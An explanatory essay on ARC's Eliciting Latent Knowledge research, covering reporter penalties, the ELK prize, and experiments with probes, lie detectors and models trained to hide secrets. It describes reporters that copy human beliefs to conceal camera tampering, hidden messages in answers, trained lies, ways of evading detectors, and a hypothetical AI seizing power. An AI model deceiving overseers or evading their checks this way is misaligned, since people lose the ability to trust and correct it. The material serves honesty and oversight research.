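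Ontology identification is only part of ELK. A predictor might train a small model while making a forecast, or search through plans for solving part of the problem. Some of its knowledge would then be in a model inside the model, and the reporter would have to solve ELK again to get at it. The researchers had only rough ideas about how to handle this. They began with ontology identification because they could study it without the nested cases, but couldn't study the nested cases without it. They were very uncertain whether ontology identification made up "50% or 5%" of the remaining difficulty of ELK.

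### Penalizing the wrong reporter

Since better labels leave the reporters tied, the researchers looked for some feature of the reporters themselves that training could penalize. In these methods, gradient descent minimizes

total = share of answers marked wrong + λ × penalty

where λ sets how much the penalty counts. If all the labels are correct, the reporter with the smaller penalty wins. A large enough difference in penalties also makes up for some bad labels. In the example with 100 misleading clips, the direct translator gets 1 percent of its answers marked wrong, which adds 0.01 to its total. If λ is 0.1, it still wins as long as its penalty is lower than the human simulator's by more than 0.1.

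A penalty on complexity should favour the direct translator over the human simulator, because the translator needs only a dictionary between the predictor's concepts and people's, while the simulator has to contain a whole model of how people think. This should hold especially if the reporter has to answer only one kind of question. But the dictionary's length depends on the predictor, unlike that of the model of people, so for some predictors the dictionary could be longer and the penalty would favour the simulator.

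Christiano and colleagues worked this out for the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by three simple rules. They imagined a predictor that tracks every cell, while people in this world see only how many cells are on in each large block and talk about objects, such as one of size five that moves diagonally. The direct translator has to store the pattern of cells that makes up each object, which is easy for an object of five cells. For an object of a million cells, it must store a million-cell pattern, while people's rules for how the object behaves may hardly be longer than before. With large enough objects, the human simulator becomes the simpler reporter and the penalty favors it. The simulator may be even simpler in practice, because a predictor that forecasts videos of people already contains a model of people that the reporter could reuse.

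To answer even one question, the human simulator must run inference over the person's whole net. The direct translator can look up what the predictor has already worked out, so it takes less computation time. This advantage can also disappear as the predictor grows. If the predictor has ten trillion variables, the translator may need to read a great many of them for each answer, while inference in the person's net takes the same time as before.

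The researchers found this counterexample less convincing than the others. Some inferences, such as working out the contents of an encrypted message, are far too hard for any reporter. The time penalty would favour honesty if developers could find questions that are hard to answer by imitating a person but easy to answer using the predictor's finished work. Encrypted messages wouldn't help, since the predictor probably couldn't decrypt them either. The researchers couldn't say whether a suitable set of questions exists, and left this for further research.

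The predictor works out the forecast video last, and the human simulator needs it to answer. The direct translator can read an earlier variable instead. Suppose a thief puts a fake picture in front of the camera and takes the diamond, and the picture tears an hour later. The direct translator can report that the diamond is gone as soon as the predictor has worked out the theft. The human simulator must wait until the predictor has worked out whether the picture will tear, because that determines what people will believe. Developers could therefore penalize a reporter for the calculation needed to produce the variables it reads, as well as for its own calculation.

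This fails when a person's belief becomes predictable before the truth does. Suppose a careful thief tampers with the camera first and will steal the diamond only if nobody can notice. After the tampering, the predictor can already tell that people will think the diamond is safe, but it may not yet have worked out whether a theft will happen. A reporter that stops as soon as it can tell what people will believe gets a smaller penalty than one that waits for the truth, and it gives the wrong answer if the diamond is stolen. *ELK prize results*, the Alignment Research Center's later account of proposals from outside researchers, notes that the same counterexample defeats several related penalties. Any penalty on the number of variables a reporter chooses to read is vulnerable if it takes fewer variables to determine what people will believe than to determine what is true.

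A direct translator works with only one predictor. For example, it might tell whether there is a diamond in the room by checking whether the predictor's 38th and 187th variables are equal, and that check would produce gibberish with a different predictor. A human simulator works with any predictor that represents video in the same way, so developers could penalize a reporter whose answers stay plausible when they swap in other predictors. Astral Codex Ten compares this to secretly playing a Chinese translator a recording in Klingon to see whether they make up a fluent translation.

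However, a human simulator could include a short description of the right predictor, spot-check the predictor against it before answering, and give nonsense if the check failed. It would then work with only one predictor, as the translator does, and the checks would take little extra calculation. This works only if the description is short, as it is when the predictor applies a few simple rules to an enormous number of variables, as in the Game of Life. A realistic predictor would also have to describe how the world starts out, including the people in it, which can't be done briefly. Christiano and colleagues doubted that this would rescue the method, but didn't consider the question completely settled.

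**Inconsistency.** People might catch a human simulator by comparing its answers about many clips, even if each answer looks reasonable. The researchers' example involves a harmless-looking action, such as reading the same spot in a computer's memory over and over, that in fact helps to corrupt the camera. Suppose the predictor gives these probabilities for clips in which the action occurs:

- a 49 percent chance that the camera is corrupted;
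- a 1 percent chance that the vault really stops the thief;
- so about a 50 percent chance that the diamond looks safe.

A person who notices the action but doesn't understand it gives corruption and a real rescue a 1 percent chance each. When the video shows a diamond, that person thinks the two explanations are equally likely. The human simulator therefore reports corruption in about 25 percent of these clips and a real rescue in another 25 percent. It reports both in only about 0.5 percent of clips, though two unrelated events this common would coincide in about 6 percent. The direct translator reports corruption in 49 percent of clips, a rescue in 1 percent, and both in about 0.5 percent, as expected for unrelated events. A person could notice and penalize the simulator's pattern without understanding the memory trick.

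Complexity theory gives some reason for hope here. A judge who questions two cooperating provers that can't talk to each other can check far harder claims than a debate can settle. A reporter is in a similar position when it answers questions about one clip without knowing which other clips people will compare it with, so giving true answers may be the easiest way to stay consistent.

But a reporter could start with a human simulator's answers and adjust them to remove the suspicious patterns. This requires information about where people's expectations are wrong. Running the huge predictor many times would reveal this but take a lot of computation, while a model only twice the size of the person's net might reveal most of the same errors. If the predictor is a trillion times larger than the person's net, these adjustments take almost no computation compared with translation. The researchers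 called this argument "very far from watertight" and thought it quite possible that some consistency check would work. They were most excited about telling the two reporters apart by why their answers are consistent, though they admitted that this idea was vague.

Each penalty makes the human simulator less likely, even if none rules it out. Several of them could therefore be useful for improving the odds, and the researchers took that view when they described what they would do if they suddenly had to make a powerful AI safe. They would train many reporters with different penalties, data and designs, and reject a plan if any reporter warned of tampering. A dishonest reporter is most likely to go wrong by giving the answer a person would give, so even one warning deserves attention. The researchers thought this approach could plausibly work for ontology identification, but would almost certainly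 fail for models large enough to do their own learning or planning.

### Why ARC chose this problem

Christiano had spent years looking for obstacles to amplification and debate, and by December 2021 he thought the most severe ones would remain even if both methods worked as intended. This judgment shaped the whole investigation, because it let the researchers assume that assistants were honest and still find that a vault AI could hide a theft. The judgment continues the argument of his 2020 essay on inaccessible information, so ARC didn't invent it to justify the project. But the evidence for it was still a set of invented cases, which can't show how often the problem would arise with a real predictor.

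The researchers also feared that a method good enough for human-level AI would fail soon afterwards, before anyone could develop a replacement. A method that depends on people catching an AI's tricks could quickly stop working once the AI became better than people at the relevant skills. Experiments on weaker systems might give little warning. They thought the danger would be much worse if AI progressed very rapidly, but gave no probability for it. Christiano expected a slower transition than Yudkowsky did, which would leave developers more time to respond.

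ARC's researchers described two kinds of optimist. Some expect ELK to be easy, perhaps because training on simple questions will produce honest reporters. Others expect that developers can put it off by using debate and similar methods to align moderately capable systems, then asking those systems to solve the rest. Nobody the researchers had spoken to imagined a safe world in which ELK was a real problem that people never solved. ARC called a worst-case solution its "plan A" because developers would then not need to rely on either hope.

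The researchers argued that the work would be useful even if they failed, since it would show what to measure and where not to trust debate. This claim is more specific than the similar one Christiano made for alignment research in 2016. Someone who has read about the human simulator knows to test a reporter on cases where the truth and people's beliefs differ.

ELK also had a definite place in a larger plan. The researchers illustrated it with Cakey, an AI that developers train to bake delicious cakes and score from 1 to 10. Once it becomes intelligent enough, Cakey seizes power and forces everyone to give it tens. They hoped to avoid this in four steps:

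1. Search for instructions that would let people with AI helpers bake cakes as good as Cakey's.
2. Solve ELK, so that people can use the knowledge in those instructions to ask ordinary questions about the world.
3. Have people score predicted futures by whether they keep humans safe and leave important decisions to their future selves.
4. Train a new AI to earn high scores.

The third step is why the researchers thought plain questions might be enough. A person needs to know whether they will be fed, healthy and free to think tomorrow, not what the ideal future looks like, because a later version of them can judge the day after. Christiano and colleagues believed much of the plan's difficulty was in the second step. They acknowledged that the new AI might still behave well only during training, but thought solving ELK would probably help with that as well, because both problems require a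 way to prefer an honest model over a dishonest one with the same score.

Their other reasons had little to do with how hard alignment is. They could study ELK without first settling what human values are or which decision theory is right. As in Christiano's earlier worst-case work, they could test ideas quickly on paper. They could usually make a proposal or counterexample more precise, so they rarely had to argue about whether it had succeeded.

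### The odds

The three researchers had different views, and the report gives percentages only for Christiano. He saw perhaps a 50 percent chance that ELK is solvable in the worst case, and a 25 percent chance of major progress within a year that would qualitatively change the picture.

In March 2021 he had also estimated a 50 percent chance that a worst-case method exists for alignment as a whole. If any such method has to solve ELK, it can't be more likely to exist than a solution to ELK. Giving both the same odds means that if ELK is solvable, the rest of alignment almost certainly is too. That fits his belief that ELK contains much of the difficulty, although his optimism may also have changed between March and December.

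The three were also jointly optimistic that by the end of 2022 they would be much closer to solving ELK, or would at least understand much better what makes it difficult. This is an easier target than the one to which Christiano gave 25 percent, since a year of competent work on almost any problem brings some progress toward either a solution or a better understanding of the difficulty. They were optimistic because they had first thought that the core of the problem was finding any loss that prefers the direct translator, and now several of their penalties seemed to handle the simplest cases. They no longer knew whether there was one fundamental difficulty or a long list of technical ones.

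The range for ontology identification matters as much as these odds. If ontology identification accounts for half of the remaining difficulty, solving it would be a large step towards solving ELK. If it accounts for 5 percent, a complete solution would leave 95 percent of the difficulty, most of it in the nested cases that ARC had postponed. Starting with ontology identification was still reasonable, because work on the nested cases depends on the simpler case. But the figures show only that ARC chose the part its researchers knew how to begin, not that this part was the hardest.

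## What the ELK prize and later experiments found

Weeks after publishing its report, ARC offered money for ideas its researchers had missed. *Prizes for ELK proposals* promised $5,000 to $50,000 for a training strategy that handled every counterexample described so far. A strategy could win without solving the problem, as long as anyone trying to break it would have to invent a new detail of the test case.

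ARC received 30 distinct proposals from 25 people before 14 January 2022. ARC's *ELK First Round Contest Winners* reports that it paid $70,000 for proposals from eight people, but the list has only seven names, with Jacob Hilton appearing twice. Sam Marks won the largest sum, $20,000. Holden Karnofsky would have won $15,000, but he sat on ARC's board. By the time the contest closed in February, ARC had received 197 proposals. It gave 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000 and 24 honorable mentions of $1,000, a total of $274,000. Excluding honorable mentions, the average prize was about $7,800, and the maximum on offer was $50,000.

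### The winning ideas

Sixteen of the winners proposed training the reporter to be useful to a second AI, which sees only the reporter's answers and has to work out, for example, what is going on inside the predictor. A direct translator's answers help the second AI because they reveal the theft, whereas a human simulator's answers add nothing to what the video already shows.

ARC's first counterexample was steganography, or hiding a message inside an innocent one. If a reporter can phrase "yes" in sixteen equally natural ways, each answer can carry four bits of hidden information. A thousand answers can then carry 4,000 bits about the predictor, even if they all wrongly say that the diamond is safe. Entrants responded by allowing only short answers and requiring the answers to fit together. ARC replied that a reporter could still hide messages in its answers about things that nobody has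 observed, such as events on the dark side of the moon. Developers can leave out irrelevant questions, but when a camera may be showing a fake picture, observation also leaves many relevant facts unsettled. ARC regarded the existence of many such facts as a substantial extra assumption about the world, so it awarded prizes to these proposals.

Marks suggested penalizing reporters whose answers change abruptly. Suppose a robber puts a screen showing a film of the diamond in front of the camera. The first attempt takes one second and each later attempt takes half as long as the one before, so the tenth takes about two thousandths of a second and falls between two camera frames. A direct translator gives nearly the same answers about the ninth and tenth attempts, but a human simulator suddenly switches from "stolen" to "safe". To use this difference, developers would have to judge from the predictor's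 internal state whether two situations are nearly the same. If the predictor stores its knowledge as sentences, adding the word "not" barely changes the state but reverses the meaning, so the direct translator would be the one whose answers change abruptly.

Three winners, including Beth Barnes with Nate Thomas, proposed training a series of gradually stronger predictors and updating the reporter a little each time. Many machine-learning researchers similarly hope that a system trained to be honest early on will stay honest because each later change is small. ARC objected that a predictor may start to represent the world in a completely new way. The honest reporter would then need a whole new translation at once, and it could be simpler to use a human simulator for the new part.

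| Other ideas | Why they might favour honesty | How they could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Show the reporter only a fixed or random part of the predictor | The part might be enough to give the truth but not enough to predict what people will believe | The predictor may store a fact in no predictable place, and predicting beliefs may need fewer parts than finding the truth |
| Compress the predictor's state before the reporter reads it | The lost detail makes people's mistakes harder to copy | The compressor could simulate people and keep only what they would believe |
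| Change one answer, rerun the predictor and check that the consequences make sense | A false answer should have strange consequences | The reporter could detect the change and invent the consequences people expect |
| Train on more and more careful human judges, then extrapolate | The judgments should approach the truth | The model may copy a slightly better judge who still misses some tampering |

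*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) revived the last idea. It trains a language model on several standards of oversight, then asks it to behave as if an ideal evaluator were watching. ARC's objection still applies because nobody can supply examples from an ideal evaluator, and a model could fit all the training data by behaving as if the evaluator were better than any in training but still not ideal.

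ARC wrote that the submissions included several perspectives and tricks that were new to it, but that most explored approaches it had already considered. This is some evidence that ARC had found most of the obvious ideas, although everyone had started from the same report. ARC's replies also described only possible failures. For the compression idea, it wasn't clear that a dishonest reporter could do the necessary calculation, and ARC acknowledged that the idea made such a reporter's job harder.

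Christiano and colleagues had hoped for significant progress by the end of 2022. That summer, Christiano wrote that ARC was designing algorithms for ELK based on heuristic arguments and looking for cases where they failed. Later in the year, ARC announced a paper on the presumption of independence, which means assuming that things are unrelated until someone finds a connection. ARC described making this idea precise as an open problem "currently central" to its approach to ELK. It did not report a solution to ELK or an explanation of why ELK is hard. ARC had found a more specific problem to work on, but this gave it at most a better understanding of the difficulty, the weaker of the two results it had hoped for.

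### Looking for truth without labels

Other researchers ran experiments on real language models. In *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) looked for a model's knowledge without using any correct answers. Their method, contrast-consistent search, relies on the fact that a statement and its negation can't both be true.

For each yes-or-no question, the researchers gave the model one text that answered "Yes" and another that answered "No". They recorded the activations, the numbers a network computes on the way to its output. They then trained a probe, a small formula that turns activations into the probability that a text is true. If p⁺ is the probability for the "Yes" text and p⁻ the probability for the "No" text, the probe minimizes

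loss = [p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²

The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. The second penalizes a probe whose probabilities are close to 0.5. A probe that gives 0.9 and 0.2 has a loss of 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05, while one that always gives 0.5 has a loss of 0.25.

On average, the probe answered 71.2 percent of questions correctly, against 67.2 percent when the researchers asked the models directly. A probe trained on the correct answers reached 83.7 percent. The researchers also put wrongly answered questions at the start of the prompt to see whether the models would imitate the mistakes. Most models didn't, but one model's accuracy fell from 80.4 to 70.9 percent, while its probe's accuracy stayed above 80 percent. The evidence that the method works when a model gives false answers therefore comes mainly from one model. The loss also doesn't determine which of its two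 groups is the true one, so the researchers used whichever choice gave the higher score.

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) proved in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* that a probe can minimize the loss without tracking truth. For any yes-or-no property of a question, such as whether it has an even number of letters, a probe can set p⁺ to 1 and p⁻ to 0 if the question has the property, and the reverse if it doesn't. Both terms of the loss are then zero, although the probe's output doesn't depend on whether the answer is true.

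The proof shows that such probes exist but not that training will find them, so the researchers tried to produce some. They added either "Banana" or "Shed", chosen at random, to each prompt containing a film review. Probes that had judged whether a review was positive fell to 50 percent accuracy, no better than guessing, and many identified the added word instead. In another test, the prompt introduced Alice as an expert on film reviews and gave her opinion, which the researchers had chosen at random. The probes predicted Alice's opinion instead of whether the review was positive.

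The prompts were artificial, but the second test reproduced a small version of the problem ARC worried about, because the probe reported what a person believed instead of what was true. Farquhar and colleagues expect later unsupervised methods to have the same difficulty separating a model's knowledge from the beliefs of a character it is simulating.

### Models with planted secrets

Mallen, Brumley and colleagues at the open research group EleutherAI trained 96 models to answer correctly when the name "Alice" appeared in the prompt and to make systematic errors when "Bob" did (*Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, 2023). In the addition task, for example, Bob's rule adds one to the first digit of the correct sum, so a model answering as Bob labels "23 + 45 = 78" true.

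The researchers trained probes only on Alice's easiest questions and tested them on Bob's hardest, where the model's answers were wrong. They measured the chance that a probe would score a random true statement above a random false one, which is 0.5 for guessing. A probe that had learned Bob's errors scored 0.53 on average, and one trained on correct answers in Alice's prompts scored 0.87. The best probe recovered 75 percent of the gap between these scores, reaching about 0.79. When the training questions weren't limited to easy ones, the best method recovered 89 percent. A separate detector, which learned only what normal activations look like, distinguished Bob's hard questions from Alice's with a score of 0.95.

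These results give some support to people who expect training on easy questions to produce an honest reporter. But those probes learned from correct answers, and probes trained with Burns's method, without labels on the training questions, recovered only about 15 percent of the gap. The researchers had also trained every model to give the correct answer to Alice, so they knew that the model contained the truth in a form people would recognize.

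Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, trained models to use a fact while denying that they knew it. One gave advice suited to a woman but said it didn't know the user's gender, another gave hints about a secret word, and a third followed instructions written in code. A weaker AI then tried to guess each secret. The most effective method was to write the first words of the model's reply, such as "My secret is:", and let the model finish it. With this method, the weaker AI guessed the secret more than 90 percent of the time in two of the three settings.

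Tools that read the models' activations also helped, but less. In an earlier draft, these tools had seemed much more effective than they should have, because training on so few examples had left traces of the secret throughout the activations. The researchers fixed this by mixing ordinary conversation into the training data.

Models can also have secrets that researchers didn't plant, as when Chinese developers train their models to censor some political subjects. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues, 2026) tested two such models with 90 questions about subjects like the Tiananmen Square protests, and checked their answers against more than 1,500 facts. The models often gave false answers but sometimes gave true ones, so they had at least some of the information. Removing the usual chat format, showing the model examples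 of truthful answers, and training it to be honest about unrelated subjects did the most to elicit true answers, but no method removed all the false ones. A censored model could also judge whether its own answers were false almost as well as an uncensored model could.

*Evaluating Honesty and Lie Detection in AI Models* reports that Anthropic researchers used similar honesty training on models that say things they believe to be false, and raised their honesty from 27 to 65 percent. *The MASK Benchmark* (2025) tested models under pressure to lie and found that larger models had more accurate beliefs but were no more honest.

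In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner had AI agents search for training methods that reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour, including deception. The best methods also worked on tests the agents hadn't seen and on larger models. But Chen and colleagues chose these behaviours because benchmarks can measure them, and they gave ELK as an example of a task that is hard to supervise.

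### Catching lies that training produced

A lie detector is a weaker tool than an honest reporter, because it only has to detect whether the model believes its own answer. Even so, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) found in *Did you lie?* that existing detectors often fail.

Experimenters first had to find models that really lie. A model trained to say that the sky is green may come to believe it, or may repeat it without any belief. Cooney and colleagues examined seven families of existing test models and found little evidence that most of them held the beliefs they were supposed to be hiding. They then trained 13 models whose written reasoning revealed the hidden belief. One of these wrote in its reasoning that the user was a woman, and so used feminine forms when it translated the user's sentence about a bakery into French. When asked directly, it said it had no information about the user's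 gender.

The researchers compared these trained lies with lies that models told on instruction. The table gives balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of lies detected and the share of honest answers correctly identified as honest. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing.

| Detector | Instructed lies | Trained lies |
|---|---|---|
| Probe on activations during the answer | 0.85 | 0.52 |
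| Probe on activations when the model answers "Did you lie?" | 0.81 | 0.65 |
| Classifier using answers to 50 unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 |

An AI judge that read the models' written reasoning scored 0.82 on trained lies. This comparison favours the judge, because the researchers had kept only the cases where the reasoning showed the hidden belief. Across 31 models of very different sizes, detectors tended to do better on instructed lies when the models were more capable. Nobody knows whether this holds for trained lies.

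The researchers also corrected an earlier result for the first probe in the table. It had seemed to catch at least 96 percent of lies while wrongly flagging 1 percent of ordinary answers. After they fixed a mistake in how the published code set the threshold, it caught 73.2 percent.

Cooney and colleagues think detectors could still be useful as one tool among many in an audit. They think current methods are far from supporting high-confidence claims about a model's beliefs, such as 95 percent confidence that it doesn't have a particular goal. An ELK solution would have to support claims at least this strong.

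Two other projects found that detectors fail on unfamiliar kinds of lies. In *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*, Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026) trained models to detect lies, but on new kinds of lies these models did barely better than models that had only been given instructions. EleutherAI's *aletheia retrospective* describes a lie-detection contest in which each of five probes tended to label lies as honest and honest answers as lies on at least one new dataset.

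Developers may be tempted to train models against a lie detector, which could make the models honest or just teach them to avoid detection. *Avoiding AI Deception* (2025) found that this training reduced deception under certain conditions, one being that the detector caught a large share of lies. The probes in Cooney's experiments were far from reliable enough on the trained lies for such training.

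### What experiments with known answers can show

In nearly all these experiments, the researchers already knew the answer they were trying to elicit from the model, because they needed it to score the method. But whenever the researchers are right, a direct translator and a human simulator get the same score, as they do in ARC's vault example.

Mallen and colleagues explain that researchers could not measure progress on questions that defeat human experts, because they would have no correct answers to compare against. Testing on harder questions than those used in training shows whether a probe generalizes, but even the hardest questions in their datasets had answers people could check. Similarly, Cooney and colleagues can study only lies that someone can detect in at least some setting, because to show that a model is lying they must first show what it believes, which is itself a kind of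 lie detection. Finke, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) also argue in *Towards Robust Model Organisms for Eliciting Latent Knowledge* that tests on models whose secrets can be drawn out with a few prompts give little evidence of whether a method will work on stronger models.

We learn more about ARC's worst case from the failures than from the successes. If Alice's opinion of a film can mislead a probe, we can't trust that probe to judge a plan that fools every scientist. A successful probe shows that people can recover knowledge from a network whose concepts are close to their own. None of these experiments reproduced ARC's hard cases, which involve foreign concepts or facts that no human knows. The successes are still useful evidence about ordinary systems, where honest reporting may be easier than in the worst case.

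### Soares's objection

In July 2022, Nate Soares, a researcher at MIRI, argued in *On how various plans miss the hard bits of the alignment challenge* that even a method that worked on today's models might fail at the most dangerous moment. He expected a "sharp left turn", in which an AI's abilities suddenly extend to many new areas but its alignment does not. He examined whether each of a series of research plans dealt with this problem.

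He presented the ELK plan through an imaginary conversation with Ryan Greenblatt, another AI safety researcher, and warned that he might be misrepresenting it. In his version, developers train a reporter alongside the AI. When the reporter shows that the AI has begun to consider deception, the developers use further training to remove the behaviour.

Soares saw two problems. First, the new abilities might not come from gradient descent. Humans gained most of their technology through culture, with little genetic change, and an AI might likewise improve by a route that its training can't easily correct. Second, the AI's concepts might quickly become unreadable. He imagined scientists who scan mammals' brains over the course of evolution and learn to decode what the animals see. Their tools stop working when one species develops language and abstract mathematics. A reporter that could keep up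 with such a change would itself be a powerful system, and developers would have to find a way to keep it honest.

Christiano replied that ARC already considered other ways an AI might gain abilities, such as searching for solutions internally, learning by trial and error while in use, or inventing new ways to think. He agreed that some of these posed real problems, but saw no reason to think any of them would defeat the plan. He argued that an AI that was aligned when it began to invent new methods would see their dangers as a problem to solve, as future humans would. He also said Soares had misunderstood the reporter. ARC wants to update it at every small step of training, starting from a reporter that was good at the step before, rather than use a separate AI to decode a finished one. He asked for a concrete example of a way of thinking that the reporter couldn't follow.

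Another ARC researcher objected that ELK was never meant to work by asking an AI whether it was being deceptive, since the AI might not know. The researcher added that ELK was meant to help developers choose the right training goal, while the sharp left turn seemed to concern whether the trained system would adopt that goal. The researcher thus conceded part of Soares's point, because even a complete solution to ELK might not address the danger he considered most important. ARC had hoped in its report that ELK would help with that danger too.

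John Wentworth, an independent alignment researcher, thought that describing the problem precisely might be the hardest part. If so, researchers who work only on failures they can already describe might never reach it. Christiano answered that he was asking for examples, not formal definitions. He said that existing methods failed in ways people could describe, and that he had seen no pattern of failures that only the sharp left turn could explain.

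Wentworth's point is a fair criticism of the worst-case method, since a training method would pass ARC's test if nobody had imagined its flaw. But Soares's argument gives researchers no way to tell whether a particular method would survive a sharp left turn. How much the argument should count against ELK depends on how likely such a turn is, and neither he nor Christiano gave odds in this exchange. Richard Ngo, another researcher whose views Soares had imagined, replied that he gave Soares's general view a probability of perhaps 20 percent. If that is right, and ELK would be useless after such a turn, the objection removes about a fifth of the expected value of solving ELK, compared with nearly all of it if the probability were 90 percent.

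## Heuristic explanations, 2022 to 2024

A direct translator and a human simulator can give the same answer to every training question for different reasons. The direct translator gives an answer because the predictor represents it as true, and the human simulator gives it because a person would believe it. Researchers can't tell the two apart by comparing these answers, but they might be able to if they could say exactly why a network gives them.

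The ELK report had described this idea as promising but vague. Within a year, ARC was working almost entirely on it. In *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* (November 2022), Christiano wrote that ARC needed a definition of an explanation, a way to check whether an explanation covers a new case, and a way to find explanations inside a large network. About a third of ARC's research went into the definition and another third into the method of checking.

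Christiano thought there was "a good chance" that no method could find the explanations. He went ahead partly because solving everything else would reduce ELK to a purely algorithmic problem, and he would count that as a contribution in itself. The cases where he couldn't see how to find an explanation also looked like cases where gradient descent couldn't learn an honest reporter even from correct labels, so any approach to ELK would have to deal with them.

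### Unrelated until someone shows a link

Mathematicians often make good guesses about statements they can't prove. Christiano, Neyman and Xu (2022), in *Formalizing the presumption of independence*, tried to turn this kind of guessing into precise rules. (Eric Neyman is another ARC researcher.) Their main tool was already common in mathematics. If we know the averages of two quantities but nothing about how they are related, we treat them as unrelated and multiply the averages:

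average of X × Y ≈ (average of X) × (average of Y)

Suppose two wires in a circuit each carry a 1 half the time and a 0 otherwise. Their product is 1 only when both carry a 1, so presuming independence gives an average of 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. If someone then traces the wires and finds that they always carry the same bit, the product equals that bit and the estimate rises to 0.5. If the wires always carry opposite bits, the estimate falls to 0. The first estimate was still a sensible guess given what was known.

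Estimating how common twin primes are shows how an estimate can change as we consider more arguments. Twin primes are primes that differ by 2, such as 11 and 13. Near one million, about one whole number in 14 is prime. If we assume that x being prime doesn't affect the chance that x + 2 is, about one x in 191 starts a twin pair. But a prime x of this size is odd, so x + 2 is odd too, which doubles its chance of being prime and raises the estimate to one in 95. Since x isn't a multiple of 3 either, x + 2 is a multiple of 3 half the time instead of a third of the time, which lowers the estimate to one in 127. Similar corrections for all the larger primes bring it to about one in 145.

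The same first step, applied to x and x + 1, also gives one in 191. This is completely wrong, because one of any two neighbouring numbers is even.

Some links are much harder to notice. For the equation a³ + b³ = c³, the presumption of independence predicts that a few whole-number solutions almost certainly exist, but there are none. An algebraic identity turns any solution into a larger one, and careful analysis shows that every large solution would have to come from a smaller one in this way, so if there are no small solutions there are none at all. Christiano and colleagues considered such a dramatic reversal unusual. They also gave a case where the method made a better prediction than Leonhard Euler, who guessed in 1769 that no fourth power is the sum of three others. The presumption of independence predicts infinitely many such sums, spread very thinly, and a counterexample was found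 in 1988.

To see how widely this reasoning applies, the researchers sampled from a list of 105 pages on unsolved problems in number theory. They estimated that they could find a convincing argument of this kind for more than three quarters of the conjectures. They warned against taking the figure too seriously, since without formal rules nobody can measure how often such arguments would support false claims.

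### Rules for an estimator

A proof checker is a program that reads a statement and a proposed proof, and accepts or rejects the proof. Christiano and colleagues wanted a counterpart called a *heuristic estimator*, which reads a quantity and any number of arguments about it, and always returns a best guess of the quantity's value.

The Alignment Research Center's *Research update* illustrates this with a sum of twenty digits. With no arguments, each digit counts as 4.5 and the estimate is 90. An argument showing that one digit is 5 changes the estimate to 5 + 19 × 4.5 = 90.5. A second argument, showing that another digit is 4, brings it back to 90. With an argument for every digit, the estimate is exact.

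Someone estimating by sampling, who had seen only the 5 and assumed that the other nineteen digits were like it, would guess 100. The ARC researchers called their own kind of estimate *deductive*, because it works forward from the definition of a thing and lets each argument change only what that argument bears on. Sampling is often more accurate. But a thousand test runs in which a circuit outputs 1 are strong evidence only that it usually does so, and for ELK the developers also need to know why.

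The researchers listed properties that a reasonable estimator should have. Its estimate of a sum should equal the sum of its estimates of the terms. Adding irrelevant arguments, or repeating or reordering relevant ones, shouldn't change the estimate. If no argument connects two quantities, the estimate of their product should be the product of their estimates. The estimates should also be consistent with proofs, so if someone proves that a quantity can't be negative, its estimate shouldn't be negative. The researchers knew of no estimator with all these properties.

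Their best attempt, *cumulant propagation*, follows a calculation step by step and keeps track of averages, variances and higher-order links between quantities. It counts any link that it doesn't track as zero. Suppose X, Y and Z each have an average of 0 and a variance of 1. Their covariance, which measures how closely two quantities move together, is 0.9 for X with Y and also for Y with Z. Nobody has worked out the covariance of X with Z, so the method sets it to zero. The average of (X − 2Y + Z)² then comes out as

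6 − 3.6 − 3.6 = −1.2

which is impossible for a square. A better guess for the missing covariance is 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, since X and Z both move with Y, and this brings the answer to 0.42. That repair works for links between pairs. For links among many quantities, the researchers knew of no repair that wouldn't make the calculation impractically slow.

Another weakness, more important for safety, is that true arguments can make an estimate worse. Someone who wants to inflate the estimated sum of twenty digits can reveal only the nines. After four of them the estimate is 36 + 16 × 4.5 = 108, even though every argument is correct. Letting two sides compete, as in debate, doesn't fix this, because one side's arguments may each move the estimate further than the other's. Christiano and colleagues thought the problem was limited to badly behaved quantities, and wrote that it would otherwise call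 the entire project into question.

*Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* (2024) adds the property that an estimator shouldn't be able to predict its own errors. For example, if it can predict that the next argument will probably move its estimate from 90 to 95, its estimate should already be 95. Like the earlier properties, this one describes how a good estimator would behave but doesn't explain how to build one.

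### Looking for the normal reason

*Mechanistic anomaly detection* means flagging an output that looks normal but came about for a different reason than normal outputs do. In Christiano's vault example, developers collect clips in which the diamond looks safe and really is. They then find an explanation inside the predictor for why it keeps looking safe, perhaps that light bounces off an arrangement of atoms that doesn't change. For each new plan, they check whether the same explanation accounts for the forecast. If a robber swaps the diamond for a fake between two frames of video, the picture stays the same but the arrangement of atoms changes, so the explanation fails. This method avoids having to translate the predictor's concepts into words, a step the other ELK proposals had struggled with.

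A real explanation would have many parts, and some tampering might slip into the training clips. Christiano's procedure allows for both. Suppose the diamond looks safe in 95 percent of clips because nobody tried to steal it, in 4.9 percent because the AI stopped a thief, and in 0.1 percent because someone tampered with the camera. The developers don't know which of these reasons are bad, but they are confident that bad reasons account for less than 0.5 percent of clips. They may leave out any reasons that together account for less than that, which here means only the tampering. If a new forecast can't be explained without the tampering, they reject the plan.

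The main fault is that, by the same arithmetic, if the AI had stopped thieves in only 0.3 percent of the training clips, the developers could leave out that reason as well, and would then reject plans that really protect the diamond. Christiano called this a severe problem. Vaniver, commenting on his post, thought it was the typical important case, since people will often want an AI to succeed for an unusual reason.

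Christiano suggested adding a different sensor, such as a pressure plate under the diamond. When the AI stops a thief, the camera and the plate both give normal readings because the diamond is still there. Tampering would require fooling each sensor separately. Developers could look for the earliest point where the causes of the two readings meet, and trust plans whose effects pass through it. He had mostly put this idea aside until ARC knew more about what its explanations would look like.

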